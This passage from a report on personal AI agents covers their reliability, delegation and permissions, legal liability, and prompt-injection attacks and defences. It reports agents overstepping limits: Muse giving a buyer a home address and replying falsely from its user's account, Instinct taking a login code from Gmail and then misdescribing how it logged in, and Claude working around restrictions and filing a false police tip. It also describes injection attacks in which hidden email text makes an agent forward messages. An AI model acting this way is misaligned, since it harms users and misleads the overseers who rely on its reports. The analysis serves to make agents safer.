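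Agents have also become better at estimating how often they succeed, but not much better at recognising which attempts failed. The researchers paired successes with failures and checked whether the agent had been more confident about the success. Random guessing would give 50%. The most accurate agent on GAIA was more confident about the success in 57% of pairs, and GPT-5.5 was in 72% of pairs on τ-bench. Under the break-even rule, a user with a costly errand can't safely delegate to an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, but could if the agent reliably identified the half of its results that were almost certainly right.

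The results on safety were better. Recent models broke the rules of τ-bench much less often than older ones, and most of these violations were not severe. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which would be among the more expensive mistakes for an agent with access to its user's bank card.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider whether they might be wrong because unpredictable failures stop mattering once they are rare enough. They reply that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course for this. They acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they don't expect progress to follow that line, because they think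 going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

The study tested agents on two benchmarks and ran them with only one program on each, which is a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. It also predates Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether the newest agents have the same weakness.

### Karpathy's decade

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years and led Tesla's self-driving team from 2017 to 2022, said people should expect a decade of agents, not a year of them. He was speaking to Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. By an agent he meant something like an employee or intern whom a company would hire. He said agents still needed more intelligence, better use of images and other media, the ability to operate a computer, and the ability to keep learning after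 training. He thought all of these problems could be solved, but said his ten-year estimate was an intuition formed over about 15 years of watching other people's predictions.

His main evidence was self-driving cars. In about 2014, an early Waymo car took him on what he remembers as a perfect drive around Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was nearly ready, but it took years more. He describes the work as a "march of nines". Raising a system's success rate from 90% to 99% takes a certain amount of work, and each further nine takes the same amount again. In his five years at Tesla, the team got through two or three nines.

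Patel objected that much of the work on self-driving cars went into basic perception and common sense, which language models already provide. Putting an agent into a new field might then be more like taking a working car to a new city. Karpathy only partly agreed, because the models still had many gaps, but he conceded that software is far easier to change than anything physical.

Inability to use a computer, one of the items on his list, is no longer a good reason to expect a long wait. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.9% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified in the month of the interview, and Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% by August 2026. Personal agents had also become mass-market products by then, sooner than many people would have guessed from the phrase "decade of agents".

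The march of nines has held up better. Between those two results, failures fell from 37.1% to 14.0%, a little over four-tenths of a nine in nine months. At that pace, agents would reach 99.9% on these tasks in about 2030. This is a very rough projection from two models on one benchmark, and faster research could bring the date forward. That is still well within Karpathy's decade, so it gives little support to the idea that agents will need the full ten years.

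The benchmarks couldn't confirm such a result anyway. To be 95% sure that an agent fails less than once in a thousand tasks, researchers need about 3,000 independent runs without a single failure. Five perfect runs of the 26 corrected τ-bench tasks would give only 130 successes, enough to rule out a failure rate above roughly 2.3%. An error in even one task's scoring key would also make it impossible to tell a very good agent from a perfect one.

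Karpathy's comparison with an employee sets a higher standard than many personal errands require. A dot that drafts invoices for its owner's approval can save time even if one draft in ten is wrong, as long as the owner spots the wrong ones before approving them.

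## Delegation: how much authority to give and when the agent should ask

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's agent Muse run his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. Late that night, he found out that Muse had agreed a price with a buyer for a computer keyboard, given out his address and arranged a pickup, and that the buyer had already come and gone. Muse had understood the task, but the problem was delegation, which means giving an agent a task together with the authority to take the actions the task needs.

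### The keyboard sale

EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) gives the clearest account of what Robb had permitted. He asked Muse to handle inquiries about the keyboard, entered his building's address as the pickup location and chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. That last choice was a standing permission, which a user gives once and which covers later actions without a new request.

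In *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, Constantin (2026) describes the evening from a screenshot Robb posted of Muse's summary. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 and messaged several times. At 9:27, Muse replied "Yep I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologized from Robb's account and offered to try again another day. An agent's summary of its own mistakes isn't independent evidence, but EconoTimes reports that the Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange and also put the wait at about 20 minutes.

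When Meta launched Muse earlier that month, it promised that Muse would check with its user before sensitive actions "like sending an email or making a purchase" (Meta, 2026). Its examples did not include telling a stranger where the user lives. Users could choose how much access Muse had to each app and read a complete record of what it had done and planned to do. A separate agent called the Sentinel had to approve anything Muse sent to the internet. For payments, a wallet service would generate a single-use card number.

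Robb and Meta at first disagreed about whether Muse had asked him. David Singleton, an executive on the Muse team, wrote that when Meta investigated similar reports it had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb answered that Muse asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer was at the building. Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was still unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used authority it already had.

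By 20 October, the two accounts were much closer. After going through the activity with Meta, Robb said he had learned that his standing permission covered a reply template containing the address. Singleton said Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Both statements can be true, because the software's rules did not require Muse to ask again before giving out the address. Robb objects to the rule itself, because he had expected permission to answer questions to be separate from permission to invite a buyer to his home. He says Meta intends to make the prompt clearer.

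Robb calls the price a lowball, but it is unclear whether he had set a minimum. The standing permission to reply also doesn't explain "Yep I'm here!", because such permission doesn't cover false replies.

### What "Allow Always" allowed

Robb's goal was to sell the keyboard. He let Muse use Marketplace messages and a pickup address, and gave it standing permission to reply. He expected Muse to ask before accepting an offer or arranging a visit, but he had no obvious place to record that expectation.

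The gap arises because software usually attaches a permission to a tool, whereas people think about consequences. To the program that checks permissions, these two tool calls are the same action:

`send_message(buyer, "Yes, it's still available.")`

`send_message(buyer, "Come round at nine. The address is ...")`

A person can tell a harmless answer from an invitation to a stranger. Arntz (2026), in *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home*, makes the broader point that an agent free to answer messages on its own may also give out private details or agree to meet someone on its user's behalf.

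An agent can also go beyond the goal itself. The investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table and left him with a $200 cancellation fee (Vogel, 2026, in *EqualAI CEO*). Finding and booking a table may use the same website and login, so limiting which sites Instinct could visit might not have prevented the fee.

### Limits that hold whatever the model does

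*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published in December 2023 by Shavit, Agarwal, Brundage and colleagues at OpenAI, proposes seven practices that cover most of the available remedies. It says companies should test whether an agent suits a task, restrict its actions and require approval for some of them, give it cautious default behaviour, make its activity easy for the user to understand, monitor it automatically, make it traceable to someone accountable, and ensure that a person can always shut it down. The paper also lists unsolved questions about each practice.

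The simplest restriction is to withhold access. Vogel, who runs the AI governance non-profit EqualAI, argues that permission to read an inbox should not automatically include permission to send email. Muse lets users grant read access to email without permission to send it. A card with a low spending limit works the same way, because the bank will refuse a payment above the limit no matter what the model decides.

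An instruction in the prompt is much weaker than a block enforced outside the model. In early 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email and told it to confirm before acting. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), the agent deleted files from her Mac, though Yue's own posts describe it deleting messages from her inbox. Yue said the inbox was so large that the software had to shorten the history to fit the model's context window, which removed her instruction. If a program outside the model had blocked deletions, shortening the history would have made no difference.

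Limits also depend on users noticing what they are granting. After some users criticised Muse, Apple said it would change macOS to make it more obvious when an agent asks for access to all the data on the computer (Nellis, 2026, *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data*).

All these limits are blunt. A minimum price would have prevented the lowball sale, but no limit on accounts or money would have protected Robb's address, because Muse had to send messages to sell anything.

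Users also can't grant authority they don't have. Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site, and the restaurant service Resy deletes the accounts of people who use automated agents. In October, financial institutions reported that personal agents were operating in customers' online accounts, and that one had called a bank without authorisation to file a complaint. Schwab's chief executive said the company was blocking unauthorised agents. David Sacks, a White House adviser, replied that customers had shared their data willingly. The bank and the customer may each have a say in whether an agent can log in, and nobody has settled what happens when they disagree.

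### Which actions need a question

An approval request is a pause in which the agent asks its user to confirm an action before taking it. Most proposals grade these requests by how costly an action is and how easily someone can undo it. For the keyboard, a sensible grading might be:

| Action | If it goes wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Is it still available?" | Another message corrects it | Act |
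| Accept an offer above the seller's minimum | The seller can back out and may get a bad rating | Act, then report |
| Accept an offer below the minimum | The seller loses money or backs out | Ask |
| Give a buyer the home address and a time | Nobody can take the address back | Ask every time |
| Pay for a courier | The money may be hard to recover | Ask, within a spending limit |

The rule given earlier for questions about preferences also works here. An agent should ask when *pC* > *q*, where *p* is now the chance that the user would object, *C* is the cost of the mistake and *q* is the cost of answering. Whether the user can undo the action affects *C*. If the user notices in time with probability *r*, and undoing the action costs *u* while an unnoticed mistake costs *L*, then

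*C* = *ru* + (1 − *r*)*L*.

Suppose an agent is about to order printer ink and there is a 5% chance that it has picked the wrong kind. Cancelling takes two minutes, returning the wrong ink takes an hour, and the user has a 90% chance of noticing the mistake before the order ships. *C* is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 60 = 7.8 minutes, and *pC* is about 0.4 minutes. If answering a question takes the user half a minute, the agent should place the order without asking. But if the shop doesn't allow cancellations, *C* is 60 minutes, *pC* is three minutes and the agent should ask first, even though the action and the agent's confidence are the same.

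Grading also reduces the number of requests. If a listing attracts 40 messages and Robb spends half a minute approving each reply, he spends 20 minutes and might as well write the replies himself. If he approves only the final deal, he spends half a minute.

Serious actions can be hard for software to recognise. A payment is easy to identify because it goes through a payment tool, but an invitation looks like any other message. The software therefore has to check the text, usually with a second language model, which can also make mistakes.

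### Levels of autonomy

Li and colleagues' five levels, described earlier, rank assistants by how much of the work the software does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), instead ranks them by what the user still does. At the first level, the user is an operator who directs the agent throughout. At the next three, the user is a collaborator, then a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, then an approver who steps in only for risky or blocked actions. At the fifth, the user is an observer who can watch and press a stop button. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent can still run at a low level.

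In these terms, Robb thought he was an approver, but his settings made him an observer, and he wasn't watching. The case also suggests that a single level for everything an agent does is too coarse. A user could reasonably be an observer while Muse answers questions about a keyboard and an approver as soon as anyone proposes to visit.

### Records and undoing

Muse kept a record of what it did and planned to do, and Robb could in principle have opened it before the buyer arrived. But people delegate errands so they don't have to watch. A record is more useful if the software alerts the user to important entries, and more useful still if the agent waits before acting on them. An agent that holds outgoing emails for ten minutes lets its user stop one without having to approve every message.

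Companies can also make more actions reversible. When Muse buys something through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, returns are free on eligible items, so buying the wrong stroller is only a minor problem. No similar service exists for undoing the disclosure of private information.

An agent needs authority even when it tries to undo a mistake. When Muse apologised to the buyer, it sent another message in Robb's name about a meeting he had never agreed to. Robb would probably have wanted the apology, but he might have preferred to explain that software had made the arrangement.

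Many failures take a long time to surface. Vogel cites a public list, kept by the security firm Manifold, of 59 incidents involving agents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, long after a 14-day right to cancel would have expired. Security controls detected only 11 of the 59. The true delay may well be longer, because the list can't include incidents that remain hidden.

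### Proving what the user authorised

Other proposals would let a shop or bank check an agent's authority for itself. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, builds on the standards that let people log in to one service with an account from another. The agent would carry three digital credentials: one identifying the user, one identifying the agent, and one, signed by the user, stating what the agent may do. A service could refuse any request outside those terms and keep the credentials as evidence.

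Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies a similar idea to shopping. When users are present, they sign a "mandate" for the exact items and price. For purchases made while they are away, they sign one in advance with conditions, such as buying two concert tickets for less than a set price as soon as they go on sale. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), proposes that when agents pass parts of a task to other agents, the permissions can only become narrower each time. It also recommends dividing a task until someone can verify the result of each part.

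These schemes would help in disputes with third parties. If Yeh had signed a mandate to search but not to book, the restaurant could have refused the booking. The schemes would have helped Robb less, because a cryptographic signature proves what a user authorised, and he had authorised automatic replies. Unless the form had asked him separately about his address, he would have signed it under the same misunderstanding.

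### The cost of asking too often

An agent can't usefully ask about everything, because people who have to approve every step soon stop reading the requests. In *Meta wants you to trust Muse, its new AI agent*, Kantra (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts, a sign of what she calls "approval fatigue".

The 93% approval rate shows that most of the requests made no difference to what the agent did, and a person who has pressed "yes" 13 times in a row has little reason to study the fourteenth request. It doesn't prove that people approve carelessly, because if 93% of the proposed actions were fine, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 93%. A better test would include some actions that the user ought to refuse and count how many the user approves.

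Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That works for programmers who have the agent open on their screens and can restore an earlier version of their code. Robb also stopped approving each action when he pressed "Allow Always", but he was out and had no earlier version to restore.

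OpenAI's dots avoid some of these requests by doing the harmless part first. The early tester with the forgotten invoice received only one request, after the invoice was finished. Checking a finished document takes much less effort than approving each step of writing it, but one invoice isn't enough to tell whether people keep checking carefully after dozens of them.

### Scoring completion and overstepping together

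An agent can overstep its authority or ask too many questions, and a company can easily reduce either problem by making the other worse. An agent that asks about everything, for example, will never overstep but will be a nuisance. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) scored completed errands and unauthorised actions on the same runs. They work for Wajo, and the main system they tested is Wajo's own assistant, Fo.

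The researchers built a simulated world of restaurants, shops, clinics and other businesses, each with a website, an inbox and a phone line, and people who write back. A language model played the user, answering the assistant's questions but never volunteering information. Sixty of the tasks contained traps. In one, the user says "see what Dana thinks" about a draft they haven't approved, and the assistant should ask before sending it. Matched controls changed one detail, so an assistant couldn't pass by refusing everything. In the control for the Dana task, the user says yes, and the assistant fails if it doesn't send the message. Another 104 errands measured completion, and each system attempted every task three times.

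| System | Errands completed | Trap runs without a violation | Controls passed | User's replies per trap run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 50% | 59% | 95% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 72% | 94% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 75% | 94% | 0.42 |
| OpenClaw | 42% | 74% | 92% | not recorded |
| Fo without guardrails | 70% | 88% | 93% | 0.77 |
| Fo | 71% | 94% | 91% | 0.82 |

The first three rows are language models with the same tools as Fo but only a one-sentence instruction to act for their user. Most of Fo's advantage in avoiding violations came from its more detailed instructions and other software. The rest came from its guardrails, which are checks that run just before an action takes effect. The guardrails did not improve the model's judgement. Fo still decided to send much the same unrequested emails, but the software held each one and asked the user. This is good evidence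 for enforcing limits outside the model.

Fo's caution meant that the simulated user had to reply to it about twice as often as to Claude Opus 5.5 in the trap runs. The gap was wider on the controls, where the answer was always yes, with 0.42 replies per run for Fo and 0.16 for Claude Opus 5.5. In most of the messages it changed, the privacy guardrail removed details the user had asked to share, such as their own travel dates.

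The finding most relevant to Robb is that no guardrail applied when a user had handed over a conversation and someone in it proposed a meeting. Fo committed the user to the meeting as readily as it did with the guardrails off, so a seller using Fo might also have had an unexpected visitor.

The ranking deserves caution. Wajo wrote the tasks, built the world and chose the graders, and it acknowledges in its blog post of the same title (2026) that the tests contain the kinds of action Fo is built to catch. The automatic graders flagged violations in ten of Fo's trap runs, but Wajo's own researchers then read them and decided that none was a clear harm. OpenClaw had fewer tools, which explains part of its low completion rate. Fo's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 in completed errands is small enough to be chance. The chart at the top of the blog post also includes Muse and Instinct, which Wajo placed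 by judgement without testing them. The comparison between Fo with and without guardrails is more trustworthy than the comparison with rivals, because Wajo had less to gain from it and only the guardrails changed.

The 6% violation rate also doesn't predict the rate in ordinary use, because it was measured in situations designed to elicit violations. The share of real errands that involve such situations is unknown. Wajo plans to release the tasks and graders so that others can run them.

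### Agents that work around a restriction

Approval requests and limits only work if the agent stops when it meets one. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case from July, covered by Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

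The cases came from tests and Anthropic's own use, so they don't show how often a personal agent does this for a customer. There is at least one similar report about a consumer product, Instinct. According to Business Insider, as relayed by Wajo, a user asked Instinct to cancel his replies to two event invitations. Instinct needed to log in, so it took a login code from his Gmail. It then told him it had used a saved session, and gave the true explanation only when he challenged it.

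Reinforcement learning may be part of the cause. Developers reward a model for runs that finish the task. A run that stops when it is denied access gets no reward, while one that finds a way around the restriction may get full marks unless the developers have thought to penalise it. The same persistence is useful when a website clears a filter or a restaurant has no table at eight. Training has to teach the model to tell an obstacle it should work around from a refusal it should accept, and the two can look much the same on a web page.

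The Instinct case shows that access to an inbox can give an agent access to every account that sends login codes there, so the list of connected apps understates what the agent can reach. It also shows why a record of an agent's actions should come from the software that executes them, since the agent's own description may be wrong.

### Who answers for the mistake

Shavit and colleagues illustrate the problem of assigning responsibility with an example. A user asks an agent for help making a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. The model's developer could have made it more reliable. The company running the agent could have required approval for purchases. The user could have declined to let an unreliable system spend money, and the airline could have asked for extra verification.

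Under the law of agency, a human agent can bind the person they act for, called the principal, in three main ways. The agent may have actual authority, based on what the principal told them. They may have apparent authority, if the principal's conduct gives an outsider good reason to believe they are authorised. Or the principal may accept the deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If Robb had asked a neighbour to sell the keyboard from his account, the buyer could have made a good case for apparent authority.

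However, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent in this legal sense. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did, and Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act likewise recognises contracts made through an "electronic agent". Users therefore probably can't escape a contract just by showing that their agent made it without telling them.

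The best-known ruling on a related question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could book at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. A page the chatbot linked to gave the opposite rule, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

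The decision comes from a small-claims body and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerns a company's chatbot giving information to the company's own customer, whereas a personal agent deals with outsiders for its user. If the same reasoning applies, the user who put the agent to work is responsible to the outsider. Robb would then be responsible to the keyboard's buyer, since the messages came from his account and the buyer had no dealings with Muse as a product.

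Whether users can then recover their losses from the company behind the agent is a harder question, and the answer often depends on terms of service that the company wrote. In California, a law in force since January 2026 prevents defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, such as that the harm was unforeseeable or partly the user's fault, and a company could try the second against anyone who pressed "Allow Always". Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed extending federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage. Vogel wants companies to decide before launch who investigates an unauthorised action, who can halt it and how they will compensate the user.

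In the European Union, a revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without proof of negligence. The directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy do not qualify on their own, which would exclude both Yeh's $200 fee and the privacy breach involving Robb's address.

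## Trust: hostile instructions, private data and divided loyalty

An agent that does its errands well and asks for approval when it should may still not deserve its user's trust. It may follow instructions that a stranger planted in something it reads. It may take information that was harmless in one setting and reveal it in another where it could do harm. Or the company behind it may earn more when the agent makes choices that are slightly worse for the user.

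### Orders and other people's text in one stream

When an agent summarises an inbox, the software around the model combines the user's request and the emails into a single block of text. The model has no separate channel for instructions, so it has to infer from wording and position which sentences come from the user. Prompt injection happens when it wrongly treats text in a web page, email or file as the user's instruction.

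The programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" in September 2022, after SQL injection, an older attack in which something typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers largely solved SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Nobody has found an equally clean way to separate instructions from data in language models, which are useful because they respond to whatever text they receive.

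Anthropic gives an example in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes how it tested the model. An attacker sends an email with hidden text that tells the agent to forward a month of internal messages. The user asks only for a summary of the inbox, but the agent forwards the messages as if the user had requested it. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the user, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

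In 2025, Willison described the combination that makes such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, though an agent that can't send anything may still be tricked into writing a false summary.

Most useful errands need all three. To book the restaurant described at the start of this report, an agent reads the user's calendar, opens web pages written by strangers and fills in a form. Removing its access to email would not prevent leaks, because the form also sends information to whoever runs the website. The combination explains only data theft, since an agent with no private data can still follow a stranger's instructions to delete files or buy the wrong thing.

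Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) gave the first detailed account of the danger in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. They planted instructions in their own web pages and opened the pages with Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then tried to get personal details out of the user or steer them towards a fraudulent link. In another test, a planted message made an email assistant built on GPT-4 send the message on to the user's contacts. These demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would work.

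AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, began to measure how well agents resist hostile instructions. It has 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, chat workspace, bank and travel agency, and 629 test cases that combine a task with an attack. The best agents completed fewer than two-thirds of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks on the best-performing agents succeeded in under 25% of cases. Low capability gave some protection at the time, since an agent that couldn't make a bank transfer would also fail when an attacker tried to trigger one.

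### Three kinds of defence

Developers can train a model to recognise and ignore planted instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposed that a model should rank its sources, with the developer's instructions above the user's, and text from tools and websites at the bottom. The trained model resisted attacks much better but sometimes refused harmless requests. This is understandable, since a user who writes "do what my landlord's email asks" wants the agent to follow text it was trained to distrust.

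Training also has to keep up with new attacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI retrained the agent in its Atlas browser after its own tests uncovered a new class of attack. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent read a planted email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter. OpenAI also said that some attacks on such browsers will probably persist, according to Fortune (2025).

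Filters work outside the model. Anthropic uses one to inspect web pages and other tool results before the model acts on them and another to block dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft also marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from trusted text.

Filters raise false alarms. In AgentDojo, a detector cut the success rate of attacks to 8%, but it flagged so much harmless text that the agent finished far fewer of its ordinary tasks. Published results also tend to overstate how well filters work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

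The third approach is to design the software so that the agent can do less harm when a stranger's text fools the model, as it sometimes will. A simple version, also tested in AgentDojo, picks the tools a task needs before the agent reads anything from outside, and blocks the rest. It cut the share of attacks that succeeded to 7.5%. But in 17% of the test cases, the attack required only tools that the task also needed.

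CaMeL, from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, goes further (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*). Suppose a user asks an agent to send Dana the address of the restaurant in Tom's email:

1. One model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds Tom's email, extracts the address and sends it to Dana.
2. A second model reads the email and returns the address. It can't call any tools.
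3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks a set of rules. One rule might forbid sending a private document to an address that came out of somebody else's email.

Nothing in Tom's email can add a step to the program. The email can still supply a false address for the restaurant, so the design is better at protecting the agent's choice of actions than at keeping its information accurate. Microsoft's FIDES takes a related approach, labelling data by how confidential it is and how far the agent can trust its source.

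CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for the same agent without protection, and used nearly three times as much text. The loss would probably be larger on open-ended errands. The first model can write some choices into the program in advance, such as trying a second restaurant if the first is full, but the program can't respond to unexpected content on a page. The action loop was useful because the agent chose each action after reading the last result, and this defence gives up part of that ability.

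### Attack rates in 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people submitted 272,000 attacks against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. Every model was successfully attacked, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The security company Gray Swan, which ran the competition, turned the attacks that worked on several models into a benchmark. In results Anthropic published in September 2026, a single attack on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% for 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has a stake in this comparison, although Gray Swan did the testing.

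Other tests in the same document show how much the rate depends on the setting and on the attacker:

| Where Claude Fable 5.1 was working | Success per attempt, no injection filters | Success per attempt, with filters | Scenarios with a success despite filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Whole computer, through the screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Programming, strongest attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

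The last row describes an extreme case. Gray Swan trained an automatic attacker on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked, and gave it 200 attempts at each. A real attacker rarely knows the target so well and risks detection with every attempt. Also, in the test without injection filters, every successful attack was on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate safeguard, meant to stop people using Claude for hacking, had sent about 64% of the requests to that model, which was easier to fool, and so weakened the protection against injection. Fable 5.1 resisted every attack in the 2,826 requests it answered itself.

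Scores from different months are hard to compare. The Decoder reported a 2.0% success rate for 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Gray Swan then added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rate for the same model was 4.8% in the September results. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 resisted hostile instructions typed into a chat better than those that arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

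The earlier reliability calculations don't apply to attacks, because ordinary mistakes happen by chance, while an attacker looks for a message that works and then sends it to everyone. A failure rate of 0.1% would be excellent for ordering groceries, but if one email in a thousand fooled the agent that read it, an attacker who sent a million would compromise about 1,000 users. The number could be far higher, because an average of 0.1% can include a few messages that nearly always succeed.

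The browser results are still a large improvement on 2023, and they came from combining training with filters. They support letting an agent browse for its user, but are weaker support for letting the same agent read the whole inbox and send messages unattended. Anthropic itself points out that every page, advertisement and embedded document could contain hostile text.

### Information and the setting it came from

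An agent can reveal private information to the wrong people even when nobody attacks it. The most useful account of this failure is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). It holds that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit the context in which it was shared. A doctor can pass a patient's medical details to a specialist without violating the patient's privacy, but not to the patient's employer.

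To describe a flow, one has to specify whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it travels, for instance in confidence or in exchange for a service. A change to any of these can turn an acceptable flow into a breach. In Gates's example of the friend who has just had surgery, the agent that orders her flowers might pass on several things:

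| What the agent passes on | Recipient | Does it fit the original setting? |
|---|---|---|
| Her address and when she is at home | Florist | Yes, the delivery needs both |
| What operation she had | Florist | No |
| What operation she had | A mutual friend's agent, which is arranging a visit | Only if she has told that friend, or would want to |
| That the user paid for the flowers | The user's bank | Yes |

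The agent might use the same messaging tool to send the information to the florist and to the mutual friend's agent, so a permission attached to the tool can't allow one message and block the other. Marking certain facts as secret doesn't help either, because some people are allowed to know about the operation.

The theory relies on established norms, which is a weakness when it is applied to agents, because people have had little time to develop norms for software that reads one person's messages and writes to another. For example, someone who tells a friend about an illness may or may not mind that the friend's agent now stores a record of it.

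*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models follow the privacy norms that do exist. The researchers began with ways of sharing private information that most people would consider wrong. They turned each into a short story, and then into a simulated errand in which the agent had already looked through emails, notes or a calendar and the model had to write the final message. They checked whether the message revealed the sensitive detail, and separately asked the model whether sharing it would be acceptable.

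Models were much better at answering questions about privacy than at protecting it while carrying out a task. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked the private detail in 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in 39%. Every case included a temptation to reveal private information, so these rates don't apply to ordinary email, and the models are now old. The gap between answering and acting is the more lasting result, because it means a company can't establish that its agent will protect private information by asking it questions about privacy.

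The researchers also rated how helpful each message was, because an agent that shared nothing would get a perfect score on leaks. The privacy guardrail on Wajo's assistant, described in the previous section, withheld too much when it removed travel dates that users wanted to share.

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues at Google, 2024) proposes limiting the private data an agent can leak by using two models. One looks at the task and selects the personal details it requires. The other talks to the outsider and receives only those details. When an outsider tried to talk an ordinary Gemini Ultra agent into revealing more, the share of data it protected fell from 94% to 45%. With the two models separated, the share was 97%. The separation is inconvenient when an outsider asks for something nobody foresaw, such as a florist who wants a phone number, because the agent has to go back for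 it.

### What personal agents collect

An agent that works through the screen collects whatever is on the screen. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Amazon alleges that Comet transmits sensitive data this way (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case*). Perplexity says login details stay on the user's device (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Both claims could be true, because a screenshot of an account page can show a name, an address and recent orders without showing a password.

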